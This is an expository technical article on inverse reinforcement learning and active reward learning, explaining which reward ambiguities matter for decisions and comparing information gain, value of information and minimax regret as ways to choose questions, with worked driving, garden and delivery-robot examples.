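# Choosing questions that resolve the reward uncertainty that matters for action

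## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, such as a demonstration of a task, a choice between two options, or a correction. The system represents these preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or course of events according to how good the person considers it. It then plans its actions to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use this method for tasks such as driving, where people can show or recognise good behaviour but cannot put it into a formula.

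Many reward functions usually fit the evidence. Only some of the differences between them would change what the system should do, and because the person's time is limited, the system should ask about those. Finding them starts with understanding what behaviour can reveal about a reward function.

### States, policies and occupancy

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the dynamics) that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Everything except the reward function makes up the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

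*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into $\theta$, which belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks, and $R$, which belongs to the task and is known to the system. A task consists of an environment and an $R$, and in each task the person maximises $Y = \theta + R$. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, $R$ might reward a completed parallel park, while $\theta$ holds the principles of good driving that nobody manages to write down. A car that optimises only $R$ could park perfectly but block in the cars next to it.

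The value of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect, which Amin and colleagues normalise and rewrite as a sum over states:

$$V^{\pi} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\,Y(s_t)\Big] = \sum_s Y(s)\,\eta^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $\eta^{\pi}(s)$ is the occupancy of state $s$, the discounted share of time that the policy spends there. The occupancies of a policy add up to 1.

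Suppose a driver travels from home to the office each morning, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The task reward is 1 for every time step at the office and 0 elsewhere. The ring road takes one step, after which the driver stays at the office, so the occupancies are 0.1 for the ring road and 0.9 for the office. The other route runs past a school and then down a side street, with occupancies of 0.1 for the school street, 0.09 for the side street and 0.81 for the office. On the task reward alone, the ring road is worth 0.9 and the school route 0.81. But the driver may also like or dislike driving past a school at drop-off time. Let $\theta_s$ be the driver's own reward for the school street, with $\theta$ zero everywhere else. The school route is then worth $0.81 + 0.1\,\theta_s$.

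### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be roughly optimal for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 both to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward for building a capable artificial agent. Economists had already been working on nearly the same problem under another name. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons and physicians picking treatments alongside the pilots and drivers that engineers study.

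What does one observed policy establish? Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem of Ng and Russell's. Let $R$ stand here for the person's whole reward, written as a list of one number per state, and let $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities under the observed policy and under action $a$. The policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

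$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The factor $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of following $\pi$ from each state, so the condition is that the person would not gain in any state by taking $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$. The condition is a set of linear inequalities in $R$ which, together with bounds on the size of the rewards, define a convex region called the feasible reward set. Every reward in this set explains the behaviour equally well. Further observations add inequalities, and the set shrinks to the rewards that satisfy all of them.

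The driver's choice of the ring road one morning implies a single inequality, $0.9 \ge 0.81 + 0.1\,\theta_s$, or $\theta_s \le 0.9$. The driver may hate the school street, not care about it, or even rather like it. Seeing the same choice on a hundred more mornings would not narrow this range, because each would imply the same inequality.

Early IRL methods dealt with this by picking one reward from the feasible set. Ng and Russell used a maximum-margin rule, which selects the reward that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the most. Amin and Singh tested a rule of this type in simulated mazes of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried a hundred random mazes and ten settings of the rule, learning from one maze each time. Even the best combination of maze and setting got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5. An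 error in the reward need not lead to an equally bad error in what the learner does, but the result suggests that a rule for choosing from the feasible set cannot replace evidence about the reward.

The other way of recording uncertainty is a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions after the evidence so far. It needs a prior and also a model of how likely a person is to act in a given way under a given reward. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give in a form equivalent to

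$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a')\big)},$$

where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ controls the noise. Near zero the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always takes the best action. A close relative, the maximum-causal-entropy model, replaces $Q^{*}$ with a version that allows for the person's noise in later steps too. Kang proves that two quite different stories lead to that relative: the person might respond to private shocks that the observer cannot see, or might simply value variety. Behaviour alone cannot tell the stories apart.

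Noise in the driver's choices makes behaviour more informative. Suppose the driver is equally likely to dislike the school street mildly ($\theta_s=-1$) or strongly ($\theta_s=-4$), and that $\beta = 10$ on the normalised values. The driver would take the ring road on 87% of mornings with mild dislike and on 99% with strong dislike. Ten ring-road mornings in a row raise the probability of strong dislike from 50% to about 79%, but they do not change the feasible set under perfect optimality. All the extra information comes from the assumed distribution of the driver's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues make the same observation about comparisons between trajectories, where answers with Boltzmann noise reveal how much better one option is and noiseless answers reveal only which is better. Skalse and colleagues also warn that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

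### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the reward uncertainty that remains in a single environment doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding the same constant $c$ to every state's reward raises every policy's value by $c$, because occupancies add up to 1, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This assumes the task never ends. If episodes can end early, a bonus per step gives the agent a reason to prolong them. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change optimal behaviour either. Amin and Singh compare it to paying someone in cents instead of dollars. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the scale of the reward does affect behaviour, but a learner can infer it only if it knows $\beta$, since doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

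When the person's own reward is the only reward, optimal behaviour can never rule out that it is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under a zero reward. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can eliminate this possibility.

Potential shaping, a less obvious case, assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. When the added terms are discounted and summed along a trajectory, they cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and not on what the person does. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as inflating the reward in one period and taking it back in the next. They also restate a theorem that, for a noisy expert of the maximum-causal-entropy kind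 and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward over states and actions fits both the expert's policy and those values. One expert therefore leaves one free number per state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the same freedom using the softmax formula, in which choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of actions at a state, so shifting all those values equally doesn't change the probabilities.

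When a reward depends on the state an action leads to, behaviour depends only on the reward's average over the possible outcomes. Suppose hard braking ends in a clean stop nine times in ten and a skid once in ten. A reward function that gives 0 for both outcomes has the same average, zero, as one that gives 1 for the stop and −9 for the skid, so no behaviour on that road can distinguish them. On ice, where braking ends in a skid half the time, the averages are 0 and −4, so the two functions can lead to different behaviour.

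The reward can also be almost anything in parts of the environment that the person's trajectories never pass through. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for noisy experts, with starting distribution and dynamics fixed, the only ambiguities in a reward over states and actions are potential shaping and changes on never-visited parts. Optimal experts leave more of the reward undetermined because they avoid places they could have reached. Their avoidance still shows that the rewards in those places are not so high that going there would have been better.

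The last kind of ambiguity is the one in the driver example. The same action is optimal for a whole range of rewards, here every $\theta_s$ below 0.9, so optimal behaviour shows only that the reward lies somewhere in that range.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows when this ambiguity does harm under the Boltzmann-rational model. In the environment where the learning took place, and if the model of the person is correct, all the rewards that fit a fully known policy rank all policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one is used. If the dynamics change in even one place, this no longer holds, and some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. This is a worst case, and it requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action,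 as in the braking example. Changing the discount factor has the same consequence, because of potential shaping.

### One policy in one place, two policies in another

The two drivers show how a harmless difference becomes harmful. Suppose roadworks slow the ring road from one step to four. Reaching the office by that route is then worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and nothing changes on the school route.

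| Morning | Ring road | School street, $\theta_s=-1$ | School street, $\theta_s=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Roadworks | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Both drivers take the ring road on an ordinary morning, but when there are roadworks the mild driver goes past the school and the strong one sits in the queue. A car that had learned $-1$ from a person whose true value was $-4$ would look faultless until the roadworks began, and would then lose 0.25 by its choice of route. The opposite mistake would lose 0.05. Amin and Singh describe a similar case in a maze, where an agent walks to one rewarding cell and passes through a second, less rewarding cell on the way. The agent's behaviour doesn't show that the second cell matters to it until someone moves the walls.

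An observer would also learn more from a morning of roadworks. Under the Boltzmann model above, one choice of the ring road when there is a queue is about as much evidence of strong dislike as seven ordinary mornings, so a learner benefits from choosing the environment in which the person acts.

### What no task could ever reveal

Amin, Jiang and Singh consider what a learner could not discover about a person's reward function even by watching them in every possible task. They call two reward functions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ behaviourally equivalent if, for every environment and every task reward $R$, $R+\theta$ and $R+\theta'$ have the same optimal policies. They prove (Proposition 1) that this is true if and only if $\theta - \theta'$ is the same constant in every state.

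Adding a constant to $\theta$ makes no difference because the occupancies add up to 1. To prove the converse, suppose $\theta$ differs from $\theta'$ by more than a constant, and choose the task reward $R = -\theta'$. A person with reward $\theta'$ then has a total reward of zero in every state and finds every policy optimal, while a person with reward $\theta$ has a higher total in some state $j$ than in some state $i$. In an environment where the only choice is to stay in $i$ or to move to $j$ and remain there, only the person with $\theta$ must move to act optimally.

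Scale is not on the list of things that cannot be recovered, although Amin and Singh had included it a year earlier. In their 2016 setting there is no task reward, and a person with reward $\theta$ behaves like a person with $2\theta$ in every environment. Adding a known task reward $R$ makes it possible to tell them apart. If $R=-\theta$, the person with $\theta$ is indifferent to everything, while the person with $2\theta$ still has a total reward of $\theta$ to pursue. Similarly, the strong driver's reward is four times the mild driver's, and with no office to get to they would always behave alike. They can be told apart by how much time at the office each will give up to avoid the school.

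The same point limits another result. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong value of $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies intact. This rescaling is harmless unless the inferred reward is added to something else. Here the task reward fixes the units, so the scale of the inferred reward matters. On ordinary mornings, a driver with a mild dislike and $\beta$ near 26 chooses exactly as a driver with a strong dislike and $\beta = 10$ does. A learner that assumed $\beta = 10$ would conclude that the first driver's dislike was strong and would queue at the roadworks unnecessarily.

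Proposition 1 also relies on a restriction by Amin and colleagues, who let the reward depend only on the state in which the person arrives. A shaping term depends on both the starting state and the arrival state, so it fits this restriction only if the potential is constant, in which case it just adds a constant to the reward. If rewards could depend on whole transitions, the ambiguity from potential shaping would remain under every change of dynamics, but shaping would never alter an optimal policy as long as the discount factor stayed fixed.

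### Decision-relevant ambiguity

Amin and colleagues write that the added constant is "merely representational and of no real consequence". The difference between two rewards that are not behaviourally equivalent can also be of no consequence in practice, because the system may never face the tasks in which they lead to different behaviour. For example, if every morning is ordinary, the system can copy the driver's route forever and never need to know $\theta_s$.

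Skalse and colleagues therefore judge ambiguity against a purpose. An application tolerates the ambiguity in the data if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that application. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test is hard to carry out and gives only a yes or a no, so that a trivial disagreement fails it just as a disastrous one does. They attach a loss to each application and ask how small the worst loss over the feasible set can be made. When the application is a choice of policy in some task $d$, the loss is regret: the value lost by following a policy $\pi$ instead of the best one for the true reward. Their measure becomes

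$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathrm{Regret}_d(\pi,\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the feasible set. With the two drivers as the only candidates and a car that must commit to one route, the answer on a morning with roadworks is 0.05, which the car achieves by queuing.

Ambiguity is decision-relevant when the rewards that are still possible imply different best actions in some decision the system will face, and resolving the ambiguity wrongly would cause a loss. In the notation above, for a stated set of tasks $D$ and a loss $\varepsilon$ that the person is willing to accept, the ambiguity in $\mathcal{F}$ is decision-relevant if the measure exceeds $\varepsilon$ for at least one task in $D$. With a posterior instead of a feasible set, an average over rewards can replace the worst case. The definition includes the loss because choosing the wrong action can make almost no difference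 to the reward. If a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, the car need not ask whether the driver's dislike is mild or strong, even though the two call for different routes.

Whether a question is relevant depends on $D$. On ordinary mornings and during the roadworks, the car takes the ring road whether $\theta_s$ is $-4$ or $-6$, so asking which value is correct would waste the driver's time. If the roadworks grow until the ring road takes nine steps, that route is worth only 0.39, while the school route is worth 0.41 to a driver at $-4$ and 0.21 to a driver at $-6$. The answer to the same question now determines the route. A designer who cannot say which tasks lie ahead has to make $D$ wide. In the limit, $D$ contains every task, and the learner must again recover the whole reward up to a constant.

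## Scoring a question: more knowledge of the reward or a better decision

A system that is uncertain about a person's reward function can usually ask many questions. To choose one, it needs an acquisition function, which scores each question before it is answered. The score can measure how much an answer would add to the system's knowledge of the reward, or how much it would improve the system's decision. A question can score very well on one measure and be worthless on the other.

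### The query loop

Most methods repeat the same cycle, which Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, outline for systems that recommend products. With the scoring step spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The system holds a posterior over reward functions. Before the first question, this is just the prior.
2. It lists the queries it could ask.
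3. For each query, it simulates every possible answer, working out how likely the answer is and what the posterior would then become.
4. It scores each query using those simulated posteriors.
5. It asks the query with the highest score and updates the posterior on the real answer.
6. It goes back to step 2, or it stops asking and acts.

The simulation needs a model of the person, $p(z\mid q,\theta)$, which gives the probability that someone with reward $\theta$ would answer query $q$ with $z$. The Boltzmann-rational model is one example. If $h$ is the evidence so far, then

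$$p(z\mid q,h)=\sum_\theta p(z\mid q,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid h),\qquad p(\theta\mid h,q,z)=\frac{p(z\mid q,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid h)}{p(z\mid q,h)}.$$

The first formula is the chance of hearing answer $z$, averaged over the rewards that are still possible. The second is Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior after hearing $z$.

### Three scores

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A quantity whose possible values have probabilities $p_i$ has an entropy of $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a known quantity has none. The information gain of a query about some quantity $X$ is

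$$\mathrm{IG}_X(q)=H(X\mid h)-\sum_z p(z\mid q,h)\,H(X\mid h,q,z).$$

$X$ is usually the reward function itself. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use this version in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when the aim is to learn the reward. But $X$ can also be something that depends on the reward, such as the best policy.

Value of information measures the expected improvement in the chosen policy:

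$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_z p(z\mid q,h)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid h,q,z}\big[V^\pi_\theta\big]-\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid h}\big[V^\pi_\theta\big].$$

Here $V^\pi_\theta$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the current task if the person's reward is $\theta$. The first term is the expected value if the system chooses its policy after hearing the answer, and the last term is the expected value if it acts now. The difference is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero exactly when the policy that looks best now would still be best after every possible answer.

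The third score needs no probabilities. It uses minimax regret, written $\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal F)$, which is the smallest worst-case regret over the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ that Lazzati and Metelli also use. The score is the fall in minimax regret that a query guarantees:

$$\mathrm{Reduction}(q)=\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal F)-\max_z \mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal F_{q,z}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{q,z}$ contains the rewards in $\mathcal{F}$ that are consistent with answer $z$. The score is pessimistic about both the reward and the answer.

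### Pavement, grass and pond

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden by one of three routes. The pavement is worth 0. The grass is worth +2 if the owner likes short cuts (probability 0.3) and −4 if the owner cares about the lawn (probability 0.7). The pond is worth −10, −20, −40 or −80 with equal probability. On average the grass is worth −2.2 and the pond −37.5, so a robot that asks nothing takes the pavement.

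If the owner says exactly how bad the pond is, the robot learns which of four equally likely values is correct and gains 2 bits. It takes the pavement whatever the answer is, so the value of information is 0. An exact answer about the grass yields only 0.88 bits. But with probability 0.3 the robot learns that it should cross the grass, which is worth 2 more than taking the pavement, so the value of information is 0.6.

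A robot that maximises information gain about the reward therefore asks about the pond first. The question would still yield 2 bits if the four possible pond values were −10, −10.1, −10.2 and −10.3, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on how far apart they are.

The grass question is also better under minimax regret. If the robot must commit to one route, the pavement has a maximum regret of 2, which occurs if the grass is worth +2, and the grass has a maximum regret of 4. An exact answer about the grass reduces the minimax regret from 2 to 0, while an exact answer about the pond leaves it at 2.

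### From medical decisions to reward functions

Value of information and minimax regret came into reward learning from preference elicitation, the study of how to question people about what they want. Researchers in that field use the term "utility" instead of "reward". Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used value of information to choose questions for decisions about prenatal testing. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman feels about the possible outcomes. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about each one in an interview.

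Each question offers a choice between some outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$. If the woman prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Since $p can be any number on that scale, there are infinitely many possible questions. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable $p$ is always one at which two strategies have equal expected utility, so the system only needs to score those values.

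They learned a prior from four fifths of the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women and tested the system on the rest. With a loose rule for when to stop, the system asked two to four questions on average, depending on the mother's age. With a strict rule, it asked six to nine. The average loss of utility was at most 0.04 under the loose rule and 0.015 under the strict one. However, the worst loss under the loose rule was 0.28, so a system that does well on average can still give one person bad advice.

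Minimax regret protects against such cases by bounding the worst loss. Regan and Boutilier (2009) used it to learn unknown rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their system keeps an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state, and it asks whether a particular reward is at least $b$. To choose which reward to ask about, it finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, then the policy that would beat it by the most under some feasible reward. It multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by the occupancy of that state and action under either policy, and asks about the reward with the largest product. This shortcut avoids simulating the answers, and it works because asking about a reward that affects neither policy's value cannot reduce the regret.

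Regan and Boutilier tested the rule in 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated people who always answered correctly. On average, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions, while 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the bounds. A comparison rule that always halves the widest gap cut the uncertainty to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, where the system divided computing resources between two servers, the regret-based rule brought regret close to zero by asking about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

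### When no single answer can change the decision

The formulas above cover only the next question, which can make value of information fail completely. Suppose the owner's answers about the grass are right only 80% of the time. If the owner says the grass is worth +2, the probability $p$ that this is true rises from 0.3 to 0.63. Crossing the grass is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 2/3, since $2p-4(1-p)$ must be positive. The robot therefore takes the pavement after either answer, so the value of information is 0.

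Two independent answers can change the decision. With probability 0.22 they both favour the grass, which raises the probability that it is worth +2 to 0.87. Crossing the grass is then worth about 1.24 on average, so the two answers together are worth 0.272. But a robot that asks only when the next answer has positive value never asks the first question, so it never gets to the second.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes the general form of this failure. If no single question can change the best decision, a one-step method never acts to reduce its uncertainty. This can happen even when every answer is exact, for example when a route is worth taking only if two separate unknowns both turn out well.

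Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole series of questions. He treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the system cannot see the state directly. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, and the system's possible actions are queries and final decisions. If $c(q)$ is the cost of a query, and if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value of holding evidence $h$ is

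$$W(h)=\max\Big\{\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid h}\big[V^\pi_\theta\big],\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\sum_z p(z\mid q,h)\,W(h,q,z)\Big]\Big\}.$$

For the noisy owner, a good plan is to ask about the grass once, and again only if the first answer is favourable, which happens 38% of the time. With a penalty of $c$ per question, the plan is worth $0.272-1.38c$, so the robot should start asking whenever $c$ is less than about 0.197.

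Planning like this quickly takes too much computation, since the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Chajewska and colleagues call the full value of information intractable and compute only the one-step version. Boutilier instead approximates the function $W$ in advance, so the system can choose quickly once the conversation begins.

Minimax regret can stall for a different reason. Suppose the garden has two separate lawns, each worth either +2 or −4, and the owner answers exactly. The pavement again has a maximum regret of 2. If the robot asks about one lawn and hears −4, the other could still be worth +2, so the maximum regret is still 2. Neither question alone is guaranteed to reduce the regret, although asking both would eliminate it. Wang and Boutilier saw such stalls in their experiments in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret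 Decision Criterion*. They then scored each question by an average over its possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is, instead of by the worst answer. This rule did considerably better than the others they tried.

Noisy answers also cause a problem for minimax regret. If the owner might answer any question wrongly, no answer rules out any reward, so the feasible set never shrinks. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) acknowledge in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that the regret-based approach does not directly account for noisy answers.

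### Information about the best route

A remedy that takes less computation than planning ahead is to keep information gain but let $X$ be the best route rather than the reward. Information gain is symmetric, so the robot can compute it as the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the robot knew $X$. The first noisy answer about the grass favours the grass with probability 0.38, so its entropy is 0.958 bits. If the robot knew the best route, it would still be unsure whether the owner would answer by mistake, so the answer would still have 0.722 bits of entropy. The answer therefore provides 0.236 bits about the best route. An answer about the pond provides none, because the pond is never the best route.

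| Question | Bits about the reward | Bits about the best route | Value of information | Guaranteed fall in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond, exact answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass, exact answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Grass, one answer that is 80% reliable | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass, two answers that are 80% reliable | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.272 | 0 |

With this score, the robot asks about the grass rather than the pond. If the first answer is favourable, the one-step value of a second answer rises from 0 to about 0.72, so value of information works normally from then on.

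But information about the best route doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose there is also a gravel path, worth 0.01 more or 0.01 less than the pavement with equal probability, and that the owner never makes mistakes about gravel. An answer about the gravel yields 0.7 bits about the best route, about three times as much as the first noisy answer about the grass, but its value is only 0.005. Bajgar and colleagues' PAC-EIG score partly accounts for the stakes by separating mistakes above a set tolerance from smaller ones, but it still counts information about whether a tiny mistake exists at all. Noisy answers also never make the robot completely certain, so another question about the grass provides about 0.1 bits even after an unfavourable first answer. The score can rank questions, but it doesn't show whether the best one is worth the owner's time.

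*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) tested the two approaches on a simulated grid of 441 cells, where the system could ask which action the person would take in any cell. One method chose questions by one-step value of information. The other, Active Sampling, asked about the cell where the system was most uncertain about the person's policy. Value of information did better on the first question at every discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.2, where only the next few steps matter, Active Sampling did no better than random questions because it didn't account for when the system would need each decision. But at 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead by the fourth question. One-step value of information is the best rule for choosing a single question, but using it to choose each question in turn doesn't always produce the best series.

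Greedy information gain has no general guarantee under noise either. Generalized binary search asks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, which amounts to maximising information gain when answers are yes or no and always correct. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that this method is near-optimal without noise but can perform very poorly with it. The paper also proves that another greedy rule, EC2, remains competitive with the best possible sequence of questions under noise.

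### What the scores cost to compute

Information gain about the reward takes the least computation, since it requires only the probability of each answer under each candidate reward. Information gain about the best policy also requires the best policy for each candidate, which the system can compute once and store. Value of information requires a new plan for every possible answer to every query. With 1,000 queries and four answers to each, the system has to solve 4,000 planning problems before it asks anything.

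Each of those problems is an ordinary planning problem. When the dynamics are known and only the reward is uncertain, a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward, because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancies. Cohn and colleagues use this fact to plan once for each answer instead of once for every combination of answer and possible reward. Their method still took much more computation than Active Sampling, and when computing time was short, a hybrid of the two could do better than either.

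Choice queries, which show the person $k$ options and ask for the favourite, allow a larger saving. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, show that the set with the highest value of information is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which the person's own pick has the highest expected utility. If we replace each option in a set with whatever the system would recommend after the person picked it, the new set is worth at least as much as a recommendation as the old set was worth as a query. So no query can be worth more than the best recommendation set. In the garden, offering pavement and grass is worth 0.6 as either a query or a recommendation, while offering pavement and pond is worth 0.

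Recommendation sets are easier to optimise because each extra option adds less to a large set than to a small one. This property, submodularity, guarantees that the greedy method, which adds the best available option one at a time, gives a nearly optimal set. In an experiment reported in Viappiani and Boutilier's 2011 summary, finding the best query among 506 options took two weeks by direct calculation and 0.93 seconds by the greedy method. Repeating the replacement step until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but this method can stop at a set that isn't the best. When people choose with Boltzmann noise, the best recommendation set is no longer guaranteed to be the best query, but it is close.

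*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* extends the idea beyond products. If the system will ask only one question, no question with $k$ possible answers is more valuable than asking which of $k$ well-chosen decisions is best. This greatly narrows the search for questions, but the person must be able to compare the decisions. Regan and Boutilier warn that comparing whole policies is mentally demanding, so a question that is ideal in theory may get a poor answer. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) makes comparisons easier by describing only a few attributes of each option. Finding the best such question is a hard combinatorial problem, so the method searches over continuous values instead.

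Minimax regret takes the most computation of the three scores in sequential tasks. Regan and Boutilier's exact method solves an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which is feasible only in small environments. A relaxed version gave average errors well under 10% and took less than three seconds in the server problem, which had 90 states. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier instead work from a list of policies that could be optimal for some feasible reward. They add and remove policies as the questions proceed because, they note, a complete list made in advance is generally too long to be much help. The computation is far easier for one-off decisions, where the time Wang and Boutilier's basic method needs to find the best question grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and to the square of the number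 of decisions.

### When to learn the whole reward

Sometimes people want to know the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues give the examples of researchers studying what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers prefer. There may be no policy to improve in such work, so information gain about the reward is the natural score, and a question like the one about the pond is a good one. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) draws the same distinction for learning in general, between estimating a whole function and finding one particular value, such as its maximum.

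The whole reward also matters when a system will face many tasks that its designer cannot predict. The pond question has no value in this garden because crossing the pond is worse than the other two routes even with the mildest possible penalty, but a task with a large enough reward for crossing would change that. If the designer can list the likely tasks and their probabilities, the system can average the value of information over them, so that a question gains value from every task in which its answer would change the policy. Boutilier considers this extension from one decision to a set of decisions straightforward. The average still gives no weight to tasks missing from the list, so the system can skip a question whose answer it will later need. A system that chooses questions by information gain about the reward needs no such list, but it may spend much of the person's time on differences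 that never affect what it does.

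## Choosing the situation in which to ask for a demonstration

Active IRL uses these scores to choose which demonstrations to ask for. In its simplest form, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the state from which the person acts. The person may demonstrate a single action or a whole trajectory from that state.

Suppose a delivery robot is learning from an office manager, who is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$. The robot can ask for a demonstration in any of three places. In the corridor, it knows that keeping left is better than keeping right, by either 0.9 or 1.4 with equal probability. At the junction, one turning is better than the other by 1, and the robot is 70% sure the left one is better. The third place is a broken lift with five buttons, none of which does anything. No choice in one place affects the others. The robot should ask about the junction, because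 nothing the manager does in the corridor or the lift could change how the robot acts.

### Uncertainty about the person's policy

Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009 with Active Sampling, which asks about the state where the learner is most uncertain about the person's policy. Cohn and colleagues give its score as

$$\bar H(s)=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}\mu_{sa}(k)\log\mu_{sa}(k),$$

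where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and $\mu_{sa}(k)$ is the posterior probability that the person's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ falls in bin $k$.

In the corridor, the manager keeps left 86% of the time if the gap is 0.9 and 94% of the time if it is 1.4. With ten bins, these two figures fall in different ones, so the score is 1 bit. At the junction, the manager turns left either 88% or 12% of the time, and the robot's 70% confidence gives a score of 0.88 bits. The robot therefore asks about the corridor, even though it already knows to keep left there.

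Bajgar and colleagues point out this weakness with a similar example. Their gaps of 4 and 6 produce probabilities above 0.999. With ten bins, both would fall in the same one, so in practice the failure occurs only with smaller gaps, like those in the corridor. The failure also depends on which policy the learner tries to predict. Cohn and colleagues apply the score to the optimal policy for each candidate reward instead of the noisy one. Keeping left then has a probability of 1 under both rewards, and the corridor scores zero. But their version still ignores the consequences of a wrong action, which they note can be catastrophic in one state and harmless in another.

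### The value of an answer

Cohn and colleagues' own method scores each state by value of information. If the robot is now in state $s_0$, the value of asking what the person would do in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s,h)\Big[V^{\pi_{h,s,a}}_{\bar\theta_{h,s,a}}(s_0)-V^{\pi_h}_{\bar\theta_{h,s,a}}(s_0)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the best policy on the present evidence, $\pi_{h,s,a}$ is the best policy after answer $a$, and $\bar\theta_{h,s,a}$ is the average reward after that answer. Both policies start from $s_0$, so an answer raises the score only by improving decisions that the robot is likely to face from where it is. The junction scores 0.18 and the other two places score zero.

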